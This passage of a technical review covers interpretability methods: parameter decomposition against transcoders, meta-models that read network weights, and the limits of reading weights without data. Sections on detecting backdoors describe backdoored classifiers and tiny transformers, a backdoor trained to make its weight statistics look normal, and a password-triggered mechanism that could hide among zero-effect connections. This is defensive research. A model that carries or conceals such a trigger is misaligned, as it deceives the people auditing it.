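An SAE gives a list of directions, but the angles between them may matter to the computation. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle, and computes the day three days later by rotating the circle by three-sevenths of a turn. An SAE might provide seven features labelled "Monday" to "Sunday". One could recover the circle from the angles between these features, but the labelled list would not explain why the model had arranged the days that way. The rotation would explain the arrangement, and a single rank-two matrix performs it for all seven days.

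This is a good reason to look at the weights, but there is little evidence yet that parameter decomposition produces such explanations for language models. The closest evidence is SPD's success with identity matrices in toy networks, and even there, finding the features that pass through the matrix would require the activations.

### Replacing the network with something else

A transcoder's extra width lets it represent functions that the MLP it imitates can't. Researchers must choose its width, nonlinearity and sparsity in advance, which Bushnaq and colleagues regard as guessing the form of the computation before studying it. Parameter components are a different set of coordinates for the original weights, so any combination of them gives weights that the original architecture could have. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this to make it easier to edit a model predictably and to anticipate its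 behavior on data unlike that used to study it. They add that parameter decomposition works the same way on attention and MLP layers, whereas researchers have had trouble finding one activation-based method that suits both.

Staying within the original architecture is useful, but it doesn't guarantee a correct decomposition. The lookup table, with one component for each training input, also consists entirely of valid weight settings, and only the ablation tests rule it out. VPD also involves many choices, including the size of its penalties, the rank of its pieces and the design of the network that predicts their importance.

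### VPD against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained both cross-layer transcoders and the common per-layer kind on the four-layer model they had decomposed with VPD. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active parts.

It isn't obvious what to count as a part. A per-layer transcoder unit in this model has 768 numbers to read with and 768 to write with. A VPD subcomponent in an MLP matrix has 3,840, but it covers only one of the MLP's two matrices. A cross-layer unit in the first layer also has 3,840, because it writes to all four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways:

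- the average number of active transcoder units per layer, or active subcomponents per matrix
- the number of active parts that contribute to one MLP's output, which includes both of VPD's matrices and cross-layer units from earlier layers
- the total number of weights in the active parts.

At a given level of sparsity, VPD raised the loss less under all three. However, the transcoders were trained to match each layer's activations, while VPD was trained to match the model's final output, which is much closer to what the loss measures. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the comparison was arguably unfair to the transcoders.

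They then trained new transcoders to match the final output, using the same KL divergence as VPD. When several transcoders replace several MLPs, each can read either the original model's residual stream, which the researchers call clean, or a stream that contains the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders can also replace one MLP at a time. The table shows the rise in loss when the transcoders were tested in the same setup they were trained in and when they were tested in a different one.

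| Replacement for the MLPs | Test matches training | Test differs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean streams | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5, on streams with errors |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on streams with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2, on clean streams |
| Per-layer transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99, with all four inserted |
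| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests | – |

VPD's advantage in sparsity disappeared when the objectives matched. The best transcoders beat VPD under test conditions similar to their training, but most of them did far worse than VPD under other conditions. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another. Suppose the first MLP should write 10 in some direction, but its transcoder writes only 8. The second transcoder can learn to add the missing 2, which its own MLP doesn't do, and the final output will be right. If the second transcoder instead receives the correct value of 10, it still adds 2, and the output is wrong.

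This is the best evidence in the comparison that a replacement can produce the right output through the wrong computation. It is less clear that parameter decomposition solves this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues partly attribute VPD's stability to its training, which masks random selections of matrices and so covers situations like those in all three tests. They trained each transcoder for only one situation. A transcoder trained on a mixture of the three might also be stable, but the experiment didn't test one. The exact sizes of the rises are also somewhat uncertain, because VPD's rise of 0.32 to 0.42 for the MLPs is larger than the 0.23 that Bushnaq and colleagues report for all 24 matrices with what seems to be the same masking rule.

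VPD compares more favorably when interpretability is also considered. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, its intruder scores were similar to those of transcoders trained layer by layer, which had worse reconstruction at the same sparsity, and higher than those of transcoders trained on the final output, which could beat VPD's reconstruction. VPD therefore offered the better combination of interpretability and reconstruction in this model, although its components were much less interpretable in Cao and colleagues' tests on larger models.

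### Does VPD split features?

VPD requires unimportant pieces to be harmless in any combination. Narrow copies of a general mechanism should therefore interfere with one another, so VPD should gain nothing from splitting the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by repeating their decomposition with half, the same, twice and four times the original number of available subcomponents (about 19,500 to 156,000). They counted a subcomponent as in use if it was active at least once per million tokens.

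The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs. (The main decomposition's figure of 9,972 uses a different definition, based on average importance.) Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same, so VPD didn't sacrifice either to use fewer pieces. By contrast, the transcoders used nearly all their units whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. Bushnaq and colleagues say they saw the same difference in every model they decomposed with SPD or VPD.

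This is strong evidence that spare capacity alone doesn't make VPD produce more pieces, which is an advantage because it removes one arbitrary choice. But a stable number of pieces doesn't prove that each one is a mechanism, since the penalties could still lead VPD to combine or divide mechanisms wrongly. SPD, for example, split some mechanisms too finely when its importance penalty was high. The capacity test varied only capacity and kept the rest of VPD's method fixed.

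A larger transcoder might contain features that a small one had no room for, so growth alone doesn't prove splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the write vectors of small and large dictionaries, counting two as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of units had more than one match in the large one. For VPD, only 2.7% of the pieces from the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

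The transcoder result suggests splitting, although two units can write in similar directions for unrelated reasons. The VPD figure is harder to interpret because VPD's pieces vary a good deal between runs, even at the same capacity. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. They matched each piece in one run to the most similar piece in another, then averaged the similarities.

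| Method | Average cosine similarity of best matches |
|---|---|
| VPD, write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD, read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one pieces | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |

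The score for whole pieces is lower partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write vectors. If the read vectors and the write vectors each match at 0.5, the whole pieces score 0.25. All three VPD scores are well above those for untrained pieces, which were 0.13 for the vectors and 0.01 for whole pieces. But if the average best match between two seeds is only 0.48, many pieces probably have no match above 0.5 in another run, let alone two. A low rate of multiple matches is therefore to be expected whether or not VPD splits mechanisms.

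If the weights contained one correct set of mechanisms and VPD found it, VPD runs with different seeds should agree closely. Runs of ordinary transcoders agree more closely than runs of VPD, although a method can consistently give the wrong answer, as SVD does when its singular values are distinct. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that networks may be degenerate enough to have a whole space of equally faithful decompositions. They could be right, but then a parameter decomposition also depends partly on chance, and the results don't show that the network alone determines VPD's components.

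### What activations offer

The most practical argument for activation methods is that they already run on much larger models. Researchers have trained SAEs on GPT-4, while the largest model VPD has decomposed in full has 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE left the model performing as well as it had after 10% of its training compute, compared with 8% to 27% for VPD's masked decomposition of all 24 matrices. The two models aren't really comparable, and the difference between them favours VPD. Loss falls more slowly as training goes on, so the same small rise in loss would normally equal a larger percentage of GPT-4's training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both models used their compute about equally efficiently.

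Activations also show which mechanisms a model uses on real data, which the weights alone don't specify. VPD relies on activations from real text throughout its training, so its components are parts of the weights as the model uses them on a particular dataset.

A network's representation of something may also be simpler than the computation that produces it. Bushnaq and colleagues needed 150 subcomponents for a fairly robust account of how a model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown". Much of what those subcomponents convey is that the subject is female, which might correspond to a single direction in the activations. A direction like this may be enough to detect when a model is representing a certain topic. But explaining how the model computed that information, or predicting what it would do if part of the computation changed, requires the subcomponents.

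Activations also help explain what parameter components mean. Someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still knows little about its purpose without knowing what A and B are. Researchers label VPD's components by looking at the texts on which they are active, much as they label SAE features.

### A transcoder as a set of gated rank-one pieces

The two approaches are also closer mathematically than their names suggest. Leaving out biases, a transcoder with read vectors v_c and write vectors u_c computes

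Σ ReLU(v_c · x) u_c = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c,

where the gate g_c is 1 if v_c · x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each term on the right is a rank-one matrix, u_c v_cᵀ, applied to x and switched on or off by a gate. On any one input, the transcoder therefore acts as a single matrix, the sum of its active pieces. Cao and colleagues use this correspondence to argue that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition in which the read vector also decides when the piece is active.

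The correspondence doesn't guarantee that a transcoder's rank-one pieces sum to the original weights, even when every output is correct. Suppose a layer has a single weight and computes y = 2x. A transcoder can imitate it with two units, one with v = 1 and u = 2, and the other with v = −1 and u = −2. For x = 3, only the first is active, and it outputs 3 × 2 = 6. For x = −3, only the second is active, and it outputs 3 × (−2) = −6. The transcoder matches the layer for every x, but each unit's rank-one piece equals 2, so the pieces sum to 4 instead of the original weight of 2. If both gates were open for x = 3, the output would be 12.

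These two units meet VPD's requirement that a few active pieces reproduce the output, but not its requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that switching on unimportant pieces does no harm. A single piece equal to 2, with its gate open on every input, would meet all three requirements.

The correspondence is also most natural when the transcoder approximates a single matrix, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments. An ordinary transcoder approximates a whole MLP, which has two matrices with a nonlinearity between them. One can still write such a transcoder as gated rank-one pieces, but together they approximate the entire layer and aren't parts of either matrix.

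Whether a transcoder counts as a parameter decomposition is therefore partly a matter of definition. Both methods use activations to choose among rank-one pieces, and techniques for training one may carry over to the other. The substantive disagreement is whether VPD's extra requirements improve the result enough to be worth adding. When Cao and colleagues added such requirements to transcoders of single matrices, performance generally got worse on many of their measures. But they could add only the random version of the ablation test, because the adversarial version would have required a meaningfully different architecture.

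## Models that take network weights as input

A meta-model is a network that takes another network's weights as input. To train one, researchers collect many trained networks, label each with a property such as its accuracy, and adjust the meta-model to predict that label from the network's weights.

### Predicting accuracy

*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers et al., 2020) trained about 120,000 small image classifiers, roughly 30,000 on each of four datasets. Each classifier had 4,970 weights. The learning rate, optimiser, share of the images used and other settings varied between classifiers, so some learned well and others stayed at chance accuracy.

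For each dataset, they fitted predictors to 15,000 classifiers and tested them on the rest. The table shows results for a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, using a predictor built from decision trees. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explain.

| Input to the predictor | Numbers per classifier | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4,970 | 0.970 |
| Weights of the last layer | 170 | 0.969 |
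| Seven statistics of all the weights together | 7 | 0.914 |
| The same statistics for each layer's weights and biases | 56 | 0.984 |
| Training settings | 7 | 0.934 |

The best predictor received only the mean, the variance and five percentiles of each layer's parameters. These statistics show signs of how well training went, although they can't show what a classifier computes. For example, classifiers were often more accurate when the biases in their first and last layers, which all started at zero, had a wider range after training.

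Predictors fitted to classifiers from one dataset could also rank classifiers trained on another. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, was between 0.60 and 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 when the dataset was the same. For 216 much larger networks, it was only 0.28 to 0.59, depending on their width. The correlation was slightly higher for accuracy on the training images, so Unterthiner and colleagues suspect that the predictor estimates how well a network fits its training data and uses this as a shortcut.

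### Reordered neurons

A meta-model that takes individual weights as input must account for the symmetries of parameter space. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons computes ReLU(2x) + 3·ReLU(−x). Listing the incoming weights and then the outgoing ones gives (2, −1, 1, 3). Swapping the neurons gives (−1, 2, 3, 1), which describes the same function. A plain meta-model's architecture doesn't guarantee that both lists get the same label, so the meta-model must learn this from examples.

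Layer statistics avoid this problem but discard too much. The list (2, −1, 3, 1) has the same numbers in each layer as the first list, but it describes 3·ReLU(2x) + ReLU(−x), which outputs 6 for x = 1 instead of 2. A model that takes weights as input must treat the first two lists alike but distinguish them from this one. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) describes three ways to do this, and probing is a fourth.

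- Graph networks work on the same kind of weight graph as the clustering studies, and apply the same rule at every node. In the example, each hidden node could multiply its incoming weight by its outgoing weight, giving 2 and −3, and the output node could add these to get −1. Swapping the neurons still gives −1, while the third list gives 5.
- Equivariant layers share weights inside the meta-model, so that reordering the input reorders the output in the same way. For two neurons with values a₁ and a₂, a linear layer of this kind computes (pa₁ + qa₂, qa₁ + pa₂). With p = 1 and q = ½, it turns (2, −1) into (1.5, 0) and (−1, 2) into (0, 1.5). Adding up the entries at the end removes the order.
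- Data augmentation adds reordered copies of each network to the training set and leaves the meta-model's design unchanged.
- Probing runs a few learned inputs through the network and gives the outputs to the meta-model. For x = 1 and x = −1, both orderings output 2 and 3, and the third list outputs 6 and 1.

According to Atkinson, graph networks tend to be slow and need a lot of memory, while equivariant layers are more efficient but need careful design for each new architecture. Earlier graph designs suited only specific architectures, such as MLPs and convolutional networks without normalisation layers, so Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023) built graphs for more varied ones.

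Augmentation can greatly improve a meta-model's accuracy. Atkinson took an image classifier with 1.2 million weights, reset the last 400,000, and retrained them to recognise one of 1,000 classes. Repeating this produced 60,000 networks. A meta-model then predicted each network's class from the retrained weights. The correct class was among its top ten predictions 47% of the time without augmentation and 86.2% with it. With augmentation, its top prediction was correct 71.3% of the time. Accuracy kept improving up to about 400 augmented copies per network.

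Atkinson then reordered neurons without moving their connected weights to match, which scrambles a network's behaviour but leaves the layer statistics the same. If the meta-model had relied only on behaviour, its accuracy should have fallen to chance. Scrambling one layer lowered accuracy but left it far above chance, and scrambling more layers lowered it further. The meta-model therefore relied partly on patterns in the weights that don't determine what the network does.

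### Recovering programs

A meta-model can also learn to describe a whole computation if there are training examples with known descriptions. RASP is a small programming language designed so that a transformer can run any program written in it, and a compiler called Tracr converts RASP programs into transformer weights. *Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023) trained meta-models to recover RASP programs from transformer weights.

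Baker generated random programs of up to 15 lines and compiled them. The meta-model, a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture, received the resulting weights in blocks of up to 512, each labelled by type. It had to output five tokens for each line of the program: an operation, three arguments (blank if not needed) and the variable that stores the result. The lines of a program can often be reordered without changing what it does, so Baker sorted them by a fixed rule to give each program a single correct answer.

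Compiled transformers are unnaturally sparse, so Baker made two harder collections. In one, a learned matrix compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. In the other, all the weights started out random and were trained until each block's output matched that of a compiled transformer.

| Transformers | Number | Tokens correct | Programs at least 90% correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
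| Compiled | 900,000 | 73.0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained to match compiled ones | 71,000 | 60.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The meta-models recovered the rough outline of many programs but almost never a whole program, and one wrong operation can change what a program computes. They often missed operations that the compiler had merged into the same MLP. The smaller collections may also explain some of the decline down the table, since the meta-models overfitted badly on the compressed transformers. Making those transformers took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

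Even the last collection is easier than ordinary trained transformers would be, because its networks had to copy a compiled transformer block by block. For an ordinary transformer, nobody has the correct program to use as a label. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* needs no labels. It rewrites a trained transformer as a RASP program, then uses causal interventions to find a small part of the program that is sufficient. This often produced simple programs for small transformers that had learned algorithmic tasks and could handle longer inputs than those in training. It seems a better way to get code than a meta-model, because the interventions check the program against the network itself.

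### Detecting backdoors

Backdoors are easier to label, because researchers can insert them deliberately. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023) trained a meta-model on about 4,000 clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. It identified backdoors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers, but had only "some success" with other kinds. Unlike the tensor similarity that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used, the meta-model doesn't need an earlier copy of the suspect network.

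The second result matters more for security because an attacker can choose a kind of backdoor that the meta-model's training didn't cover. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether a model that reads weights could detect backdoors without having trained on any. They gave a language model with 3 billion weights the matrices of tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights each. A learned map converted each matrix row into a vector the size of the language model's token vectors. The language model was then asked a question about the transformer, such as whether it had dead neurons.

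Some of the roughly 4,400 training transformers were clean, and others had faults such as amplified attention weights or disabled neurons. The fault most similar to a backdoor was a token that pushed the prediction towards one class wherever it appeared. To look for backdoors, the researchers combined the answers to 13 questions into a single score. The table compares this score with one they designed by hand from the value and output matrices. Each figure is the probability that a backdoored transformer scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

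| Backdoor | Hand-designed score | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| The same, trained to make its weight statistics look normal | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the last position, largely bypassing attention | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Trigger at the first position, with 50 times less emphasis in training | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The language model did slightly worse than the hand-designed score on the attack that score suited best, but much better on the last two. In a separate test on the first kind alone, it could detect 94% of backdoors while wrongly flagging 20% of clean transformers. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, it would flag about 21 of the 100, and at most one of those would have a backdoor.

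Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that their reader detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not its mechanism. They had also tried to train the language model to simulate the tiny transformers from their weights, but its accuracy on a whole MLP block stopped at 45%. A classifier given only the vector entering the block reached 45.1%, so they concluded that the language model had not been using the MLP's matrices. The language model reached 99% when it did only one matrix multiplication at a time and ordinary code did the rest. Starting the backdoor reader from this simulator reduced its overall score from 0.81 to 0.73.

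### Reading what fine-tuning changed

A full-sized language model has far too many weights to list in this way. Kabra and colleagues expect the approach to become impractical beyond a few million weights. The changes made by fine-tuning can often be described with far fewer numbers. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves each original matrix W in place and adds a product BA, where B has few columns and A has few rows. Adapters for the same base model also share an order of neurons, which removes much of the permutation problem.

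However, as with the paired matrices in an attention head, the factors are partly arbitrary. For example, B = (2, 0)ᵀ with A = (1, 3) and B = (1, 0)ᵀ with A = (2, 6) both add the matrix [2, 6; 0, 0]. A meta-model that takes B and A as separate inputs may fit this arbitrary difference. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) first converts every adapter to a standard form. It uses QR decomposition, which writes each factor as a set of orthogonal directions and a small square matrix, and then applies SVD. It reports strong results at predicting an adapter's attributes and performance and at retrieving adapters from a collection. SVD suits this task because the pieces only need to be the same for equivalent adapters and don't have to be mechanisms.

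A meta-model's accuracy can depend heavily on its design. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) compares two probing methods that classify adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion. On an easier collection, ProbeX classified 98.5% of adapters correctly and MVProbe 99.8%. On a harder one, ProbeX fell to 35.8% while MVProbe reached 97.9%. A meta-model's failure therefore doesn't show that the weights lack the information.

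Reading the weights may also be unnecessary if one can run the model. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) describes earlier work that compared language models by how fine-tuning shifted their activations on generic prompts. These shifts grouped models by the subject of their training data, whereas flattened weights grouped them poorly. In the paper's own experiments, a classifier had to identify the subject for models fine-tuned on datasets that none of its training models had used. Features of the models' outputs were competitive with activations on this task.

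Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train language models to describe in words how fine-tuning has changed them. The fine-tuned model produces the description itself, so no other model has to take in millions of weights as input. Kabra and colleagues contrast this with their own reader, which examines other networks and needs no base model for comparison. A description can convey much more than a label such as "backdoored", but a fluent description can also be wrong, especially for a change unlike those the model was trained to describe, so one would need to confirm it by testing the model's behaviour.

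### Labels, transfer and missing mechanisms

Meta-models need many labelled networks even for simple questions. Atkinson trained one to tell whether a recurrent network with 5,000 weights had learned the text pattern "any number of a's" or "an even number of a's". Its mean squared error was 0.72 after training on 60,000 networks, 0.08 after 120,000 and 0.008 after 640,000. Researchers can generate that many tiny networks, but not that many large language models. Because labels for interpretability are hard to collect, *Pre-Training Meta-Models for Interpretability* tests whether pre-training on unlabelled networks helps.

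Labels are also hardest to get for the properties people most want to discover. Atkinson points out that researchers usually have to train a property into a network to label it, and if they already knew how to identify it elsewhere, they wouldn't need the meta-model. They have to hope that what the meta-model learns from artificial cases applies to natural ones. His own meta-model for image classes transferred weakly to networks trained to recognise two classes instead of one, even though the change in the task was small. Its top two guesses included at least one of the classes 28.8% of the time and both 1.4% of the time, and both rates are well above chance.

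If near-copies of the same network are in both the training and test sets, a predictor can score well by recognising them. In one study's collection of networks, those that differed only in their random seed varied about 100 times less in the property being predicted than the collection as a whole. A later study by Unterthiner and colleagues avoided such near-copies by training only one network for each combination of settings.

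Most existing meta-models are also much larger than the networks they take as input. Atkinson's meta-model had 400 million weights and took 400,000 as input, and the backdoor reader had over a million times as many weights as the networks it analyzed. At either ratio, a meta-model for a modern language model would be too large to build, so it would have to work on a compressed form of the weights or on small parts of the network.

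A correct prediction from a meta-model usually leaves the mechanism unknown. Detecting a backdoor this way doesn't identify which weights to remove, and the meta-model is itself a large network that would need to be interpreted. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* describes the approach as non-mechanistic but under-researched. Atkinson thinks it could complement activation-based methods, which can miss behaviour that appears only on very unusual inputs.

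## How far weights can be read without data

Most meta-models receive a network's weights but none of the text or images that the network normally processes. People who hope to understand a network this way may be claiming that the weights contain the whole computation, that the weights alone are enough to find its parts, or that they are also enough to name those parts.

A network's weights and architecture determine its output for every possible input. But they don't specify which inputs the network will receive, and the best way to divide the computation and name its parts depends on those inputs.

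### One matrix, two sets of inputs

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by W = [3, 0; 0, 1]. The input's first entry is 1 for French texts and 0 for others, and its second entry is 1 for legal texts and 0 for others. One collection contains only French contracts, so every input is (1, 1). Another contains French novels and English contracts, so every input is (1, 0) or (0, 1).

For the French contracts, one rank-one piece is enough. The piece [1.5, 1.5; 0.5, 0.5] reads the direction (1, 1) and gives the correct output, (3, 1). The rest of W, [1.5, −1.5; −0.5, 0.5], reads (1, −1) and outputs zero on these texts, so we can ablate it by any amount. In the second collection, every text would need both of these pieces. [3, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, 1] work better there because they read two separate directions and are active one at a time. SVD returns this second pair for either collection because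 it uses only W.

Data doesn't always determine the decomposition either. The piece [3, 0; 1, 0] also outputs (3, 1) for every French contract, and its remainder, [0, 0; −1, 1], again outputs zero. This piece reads only whether a text is French, while the earlier one reads both properties, but a dataset of only French contracts can't distinguish between them.

### What each method takes from data

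The table compares the main methods. Cao and colleagues' method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), uses activation features to switch rank-one pieces on and off.

| Method | Data for finding the parts | Data for naming them |
|---|---|---|
| SVD with vocabulary projection | None | None beyond the model's own vocabulary |
| Bilinear eigenvectors | None for a classifier; in a language model, activations to train the SAE that supplies output directions | None if the eigenvectors are readable as images; otherwise, texts that activate the SAE features |
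| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Activations from thousands to millions of tokens, or none | Texts on which a piece is strongly active |
| APD, SPD and VPD | Inputs from the training distribution and the network's outputs on them | Inputs on which a component is important |
| ASPD | Activations in the residual stream and at the matrix's output, from 2 billion tokens | Texts on which a piece is active |

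Methods that use data need very different amounts of it. For one matrix in a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, Yan and colleagues fitted their sparse factors using activations from only 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. A sparser version used about a million tokens. The transcoders they compared it with used 67 million and 134 million, and a modified VPD used 200 million. Less data can also mean narrower coverage, as in the SPD study of GPT-2 small, which covered only two sentences.

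Methods that use no data still make an assumption about the inputs. Dropping the smallest singular values from the SVD of W minimises the squared difference between W and its approximation, which equals the average squared error in the output if the inputs are random noise with no preferred direction. The tensor similarity that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used to compare polynomial networks likewise measures agreement on Gaussian noise. Real activations are far more concentrated in certain directions.

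### Factorising a matrix with no data

Yan and colleagues measured how much this assumption degrades the results. Their method approximates W by a product of two sparse matrices, AB, normally chosen to keep the outputs accurate on recorded activations. A zero-data variant instead makes AB as close as possible to W itself.

The two aims can conflict. Suppose a neuron computes 3x₁ + 2x₂ and we can keep only one weight. Looking at the weights alone, we would keep the 3. But if x₁ is always 1 or −1 and x₂ is always 5 or −5, deleting the 2 causes a squared error of 100, while deleting the 3 causes a squared error of 9.

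For an MLP matrix from GPT-2 small, accuracy in the weights was again a poor guide to accuracy in behaviour. When the factors had a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, the zero-data version had a relative weight error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations. But with very sparse factors, the model predicted text better using the version fitted to activations.

The zero-data pieces were still useful for finding circuits. In a less sparse version, three pieces kept 96.2% of the model's score on a task about Python documentation, and 256 pieces kept 98.6% on a task about predicting a later year. Results were weakest on gendered pronouns. These percentages may overstate how well the method works, since the rest of the model stayed intact and might do much of each task without this matrix. Choosing the pieces also relied on examples of each task, so only the factorisation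 used no data.

Researchers could apply the variant to every saved copy of a network during training without collecting activations each time, though Yan and colleagues have not yet tried this. They warn that their pieces aren't unique and can depend on the starting point, the chosen sparsity and the data.

### Naming the parts

A part of a network can be named from its weights alone only if those weights can be linked to something a person can read. In a language model, the vocabulary provides this link. The transcoder unit in GPT-2 small whose strongest tokens were endings of European surnames could be named this way.

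*Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature in layer 20 of a language model that could not be interpreted from its connections to tokens alone. The tokens most strongly connected to the feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". All three are the second halves of names, which suggests a label for the feature, but none of them activated it when the researchers ran them through the model. The feature depended on strong input from an earlier feature, and that connection was visible in the weights. *Circuit Insights* therefore proposes WeightLens, a method that uses connections from earlier features as well as from tokens.

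*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) argues that listing the nearest tokens captures only part of a direction's meaning. It applies SVD to attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and interprets the resulting directions without images.

Better labels would still need testing. Shi and colleagues point out that a network doesn't necessarily use a feature just because someone can describe it well. Descriptions based on data need testing too. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test their descriptions of single weights on text they didn't use to produce those descriptions.

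### Interference weights

A connection can have a large weight and still serve no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) traces such connections to superposition. If two layers represent more features than they have dimensions, the effective weights between those features can't all be set independently. Some connections, called interference weights, exist only because the feature directions overlap.

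In the toy network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, for example, the matrix WᵀW lists the connection from each feature to each output. Ideally, each feature would connect only to its own output, but each also has connections of 0.31 to two other outputs and −0.81 to the remaining two. Someone reading the matrix might conclude that the network has learned to make features suppress one another, although nothing in its task calls for this. These extra connections do little harm as long as the features rarely occur together.

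Interference weights can also have a larger sum of squares than the intended weights. Olah and colleagues trained a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, which has 100 intended weights and 9,900 interference weights. If every feature direction has length 1, the squares of the intended weights add up to 100. The squares of the interference weights add up to at least 400, however the directions are arranged, so their root-mean-square size is at least 0.2.

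In that network, the real weights were mostly larger than the interference weights. Training a second copy from a different random start also helped to separate them, because the real weights were strongly positive in both copies while the interference weights differed. But in a network with 128 features and 16 dimensions, trained to imitate a more complicated circuit, the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold can separate them.

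Olah and colleagues give two ways to define interference. One subtracts the weights that an ideal network without superposition would have. The other deletes each connection separately and checks whether the loss rises. Both are impractical for large models, since 10 million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections. They tested signs of a real connection that are easier to compute, such as its size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. These worked better at finding the connections that matter most to the loss than at finding every real one. They call this work preliminary and express low confidence in it.

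In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then measured interference in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million weights. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and calculated all of the roughly 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and next-token scores.

The token "IN" has its strongest direct connection to "utions", which never follows it in the training text. Whenever this connection affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Vocabulary projection can therefore mislead, because it ranks tokens by this kind of connection. This result doesn't depend on having found the right features, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

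Turner and colleagues ranked connections by estimating how much deleting each one would change the model's output probabilities. For a connection of size w from a token to a possible next token with probability p, the estimate is ½w²p(1 − p), averaged over the text. Where the first token occurs, a connection of size 4 to a next token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000008. A connection of size 1 to a next token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, about 13,000 times as much.

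This ranking moved "utions" far down the list for "IN" and put plausible endings, such as "T" and "E", at the top. Deleting the 70% of connections with the smallest estimated effects raised the loss, initially 3.38, by only about 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of weights in the original model. Almost half of the connections in a random sample reduced the loss on average, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

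Removing interference therefore makes individual lists easier to read but doesn't make the whole model readable. Turner and colleagues suspect that this will require a better set of features. They also expect the connections between APD or VPD components to contain similar interference.

### Mechanisms the data never trigger

Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone don't determine which mechanisms a model uses, and the evidence supports them. The French contracts show why in principle, and the connection from "IN" to "utions" is an example in a trained model. A method that uses data may still not find the right mechanisms. VPD uses a great deal of data, but its components vary considerably between random seeds.

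The opposite concern is that a method can describe only the mechanisms that its data trigger. A decomposition fitted to French contracts would treat the piece that reads (1, −1) as unimportant. On a French novel, the remaining piece would then give an output of (1.5, 0.5) instead of (3, 0). VPD requires all the pieces and the remainder to sum to the original weights, so the missing computation would still be somewhere in the decomposition. But Bushnaq and colleagues judge importance on the texts they use, so a mechanism that none of those texts triggers would be assigned no importance, and there would be no examples from which to name it.

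There is some evidence that weights can reveal behaviour that ordinary data miss. Pearce and colleagues used the weights of a very simple network, a one-layer bilinear classifier, to build a pattern that caused errors by changing only border pixels, which are rarely active in real images. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues detected a backdoor more clearly by comparing weights than by comparing outputs on clean images, but they needed a copy of the model from before the backdoor was added. Neither study shows that anyone can find all such behaviour in a language model.

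A rarely triggered mechanism can also be hard to distinguish from interference, because both may consist of large connections with no effect on ordinary text. In Turner and colleagues' model, about 16 million connections had an estimated effect of zero over 537 million tokens. If one of them implemented a response to a password that never appeared in that text, it would also have an estimated effect of zero and be deleted with the interference. Keeping all the zero-effect connections would leave millions of candidates to investigate.

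Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference when studying a model's alignment, or that it at least matters much less than the real weights, but they aren't fully convinced. Interference may be one cause of adversarial examples. If so, an unusual input could make a supposedly irrelevant connection matter. Adding unusual inputs to the data would expose more of these connections, but only the ones those inputs trigger.

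## Uses in editing, auditing and safety

Researchers can test an account of a model's weights by using it to edit or audit the model. If a subcomponent's label is correct, changing that subcomponent should alter one behaviour and leave the others alone. If fine-tuning has added a behaviour, the change in the weights should give some sign of what it is. Researchers have tried both uses on models with up to 8 billion weights.
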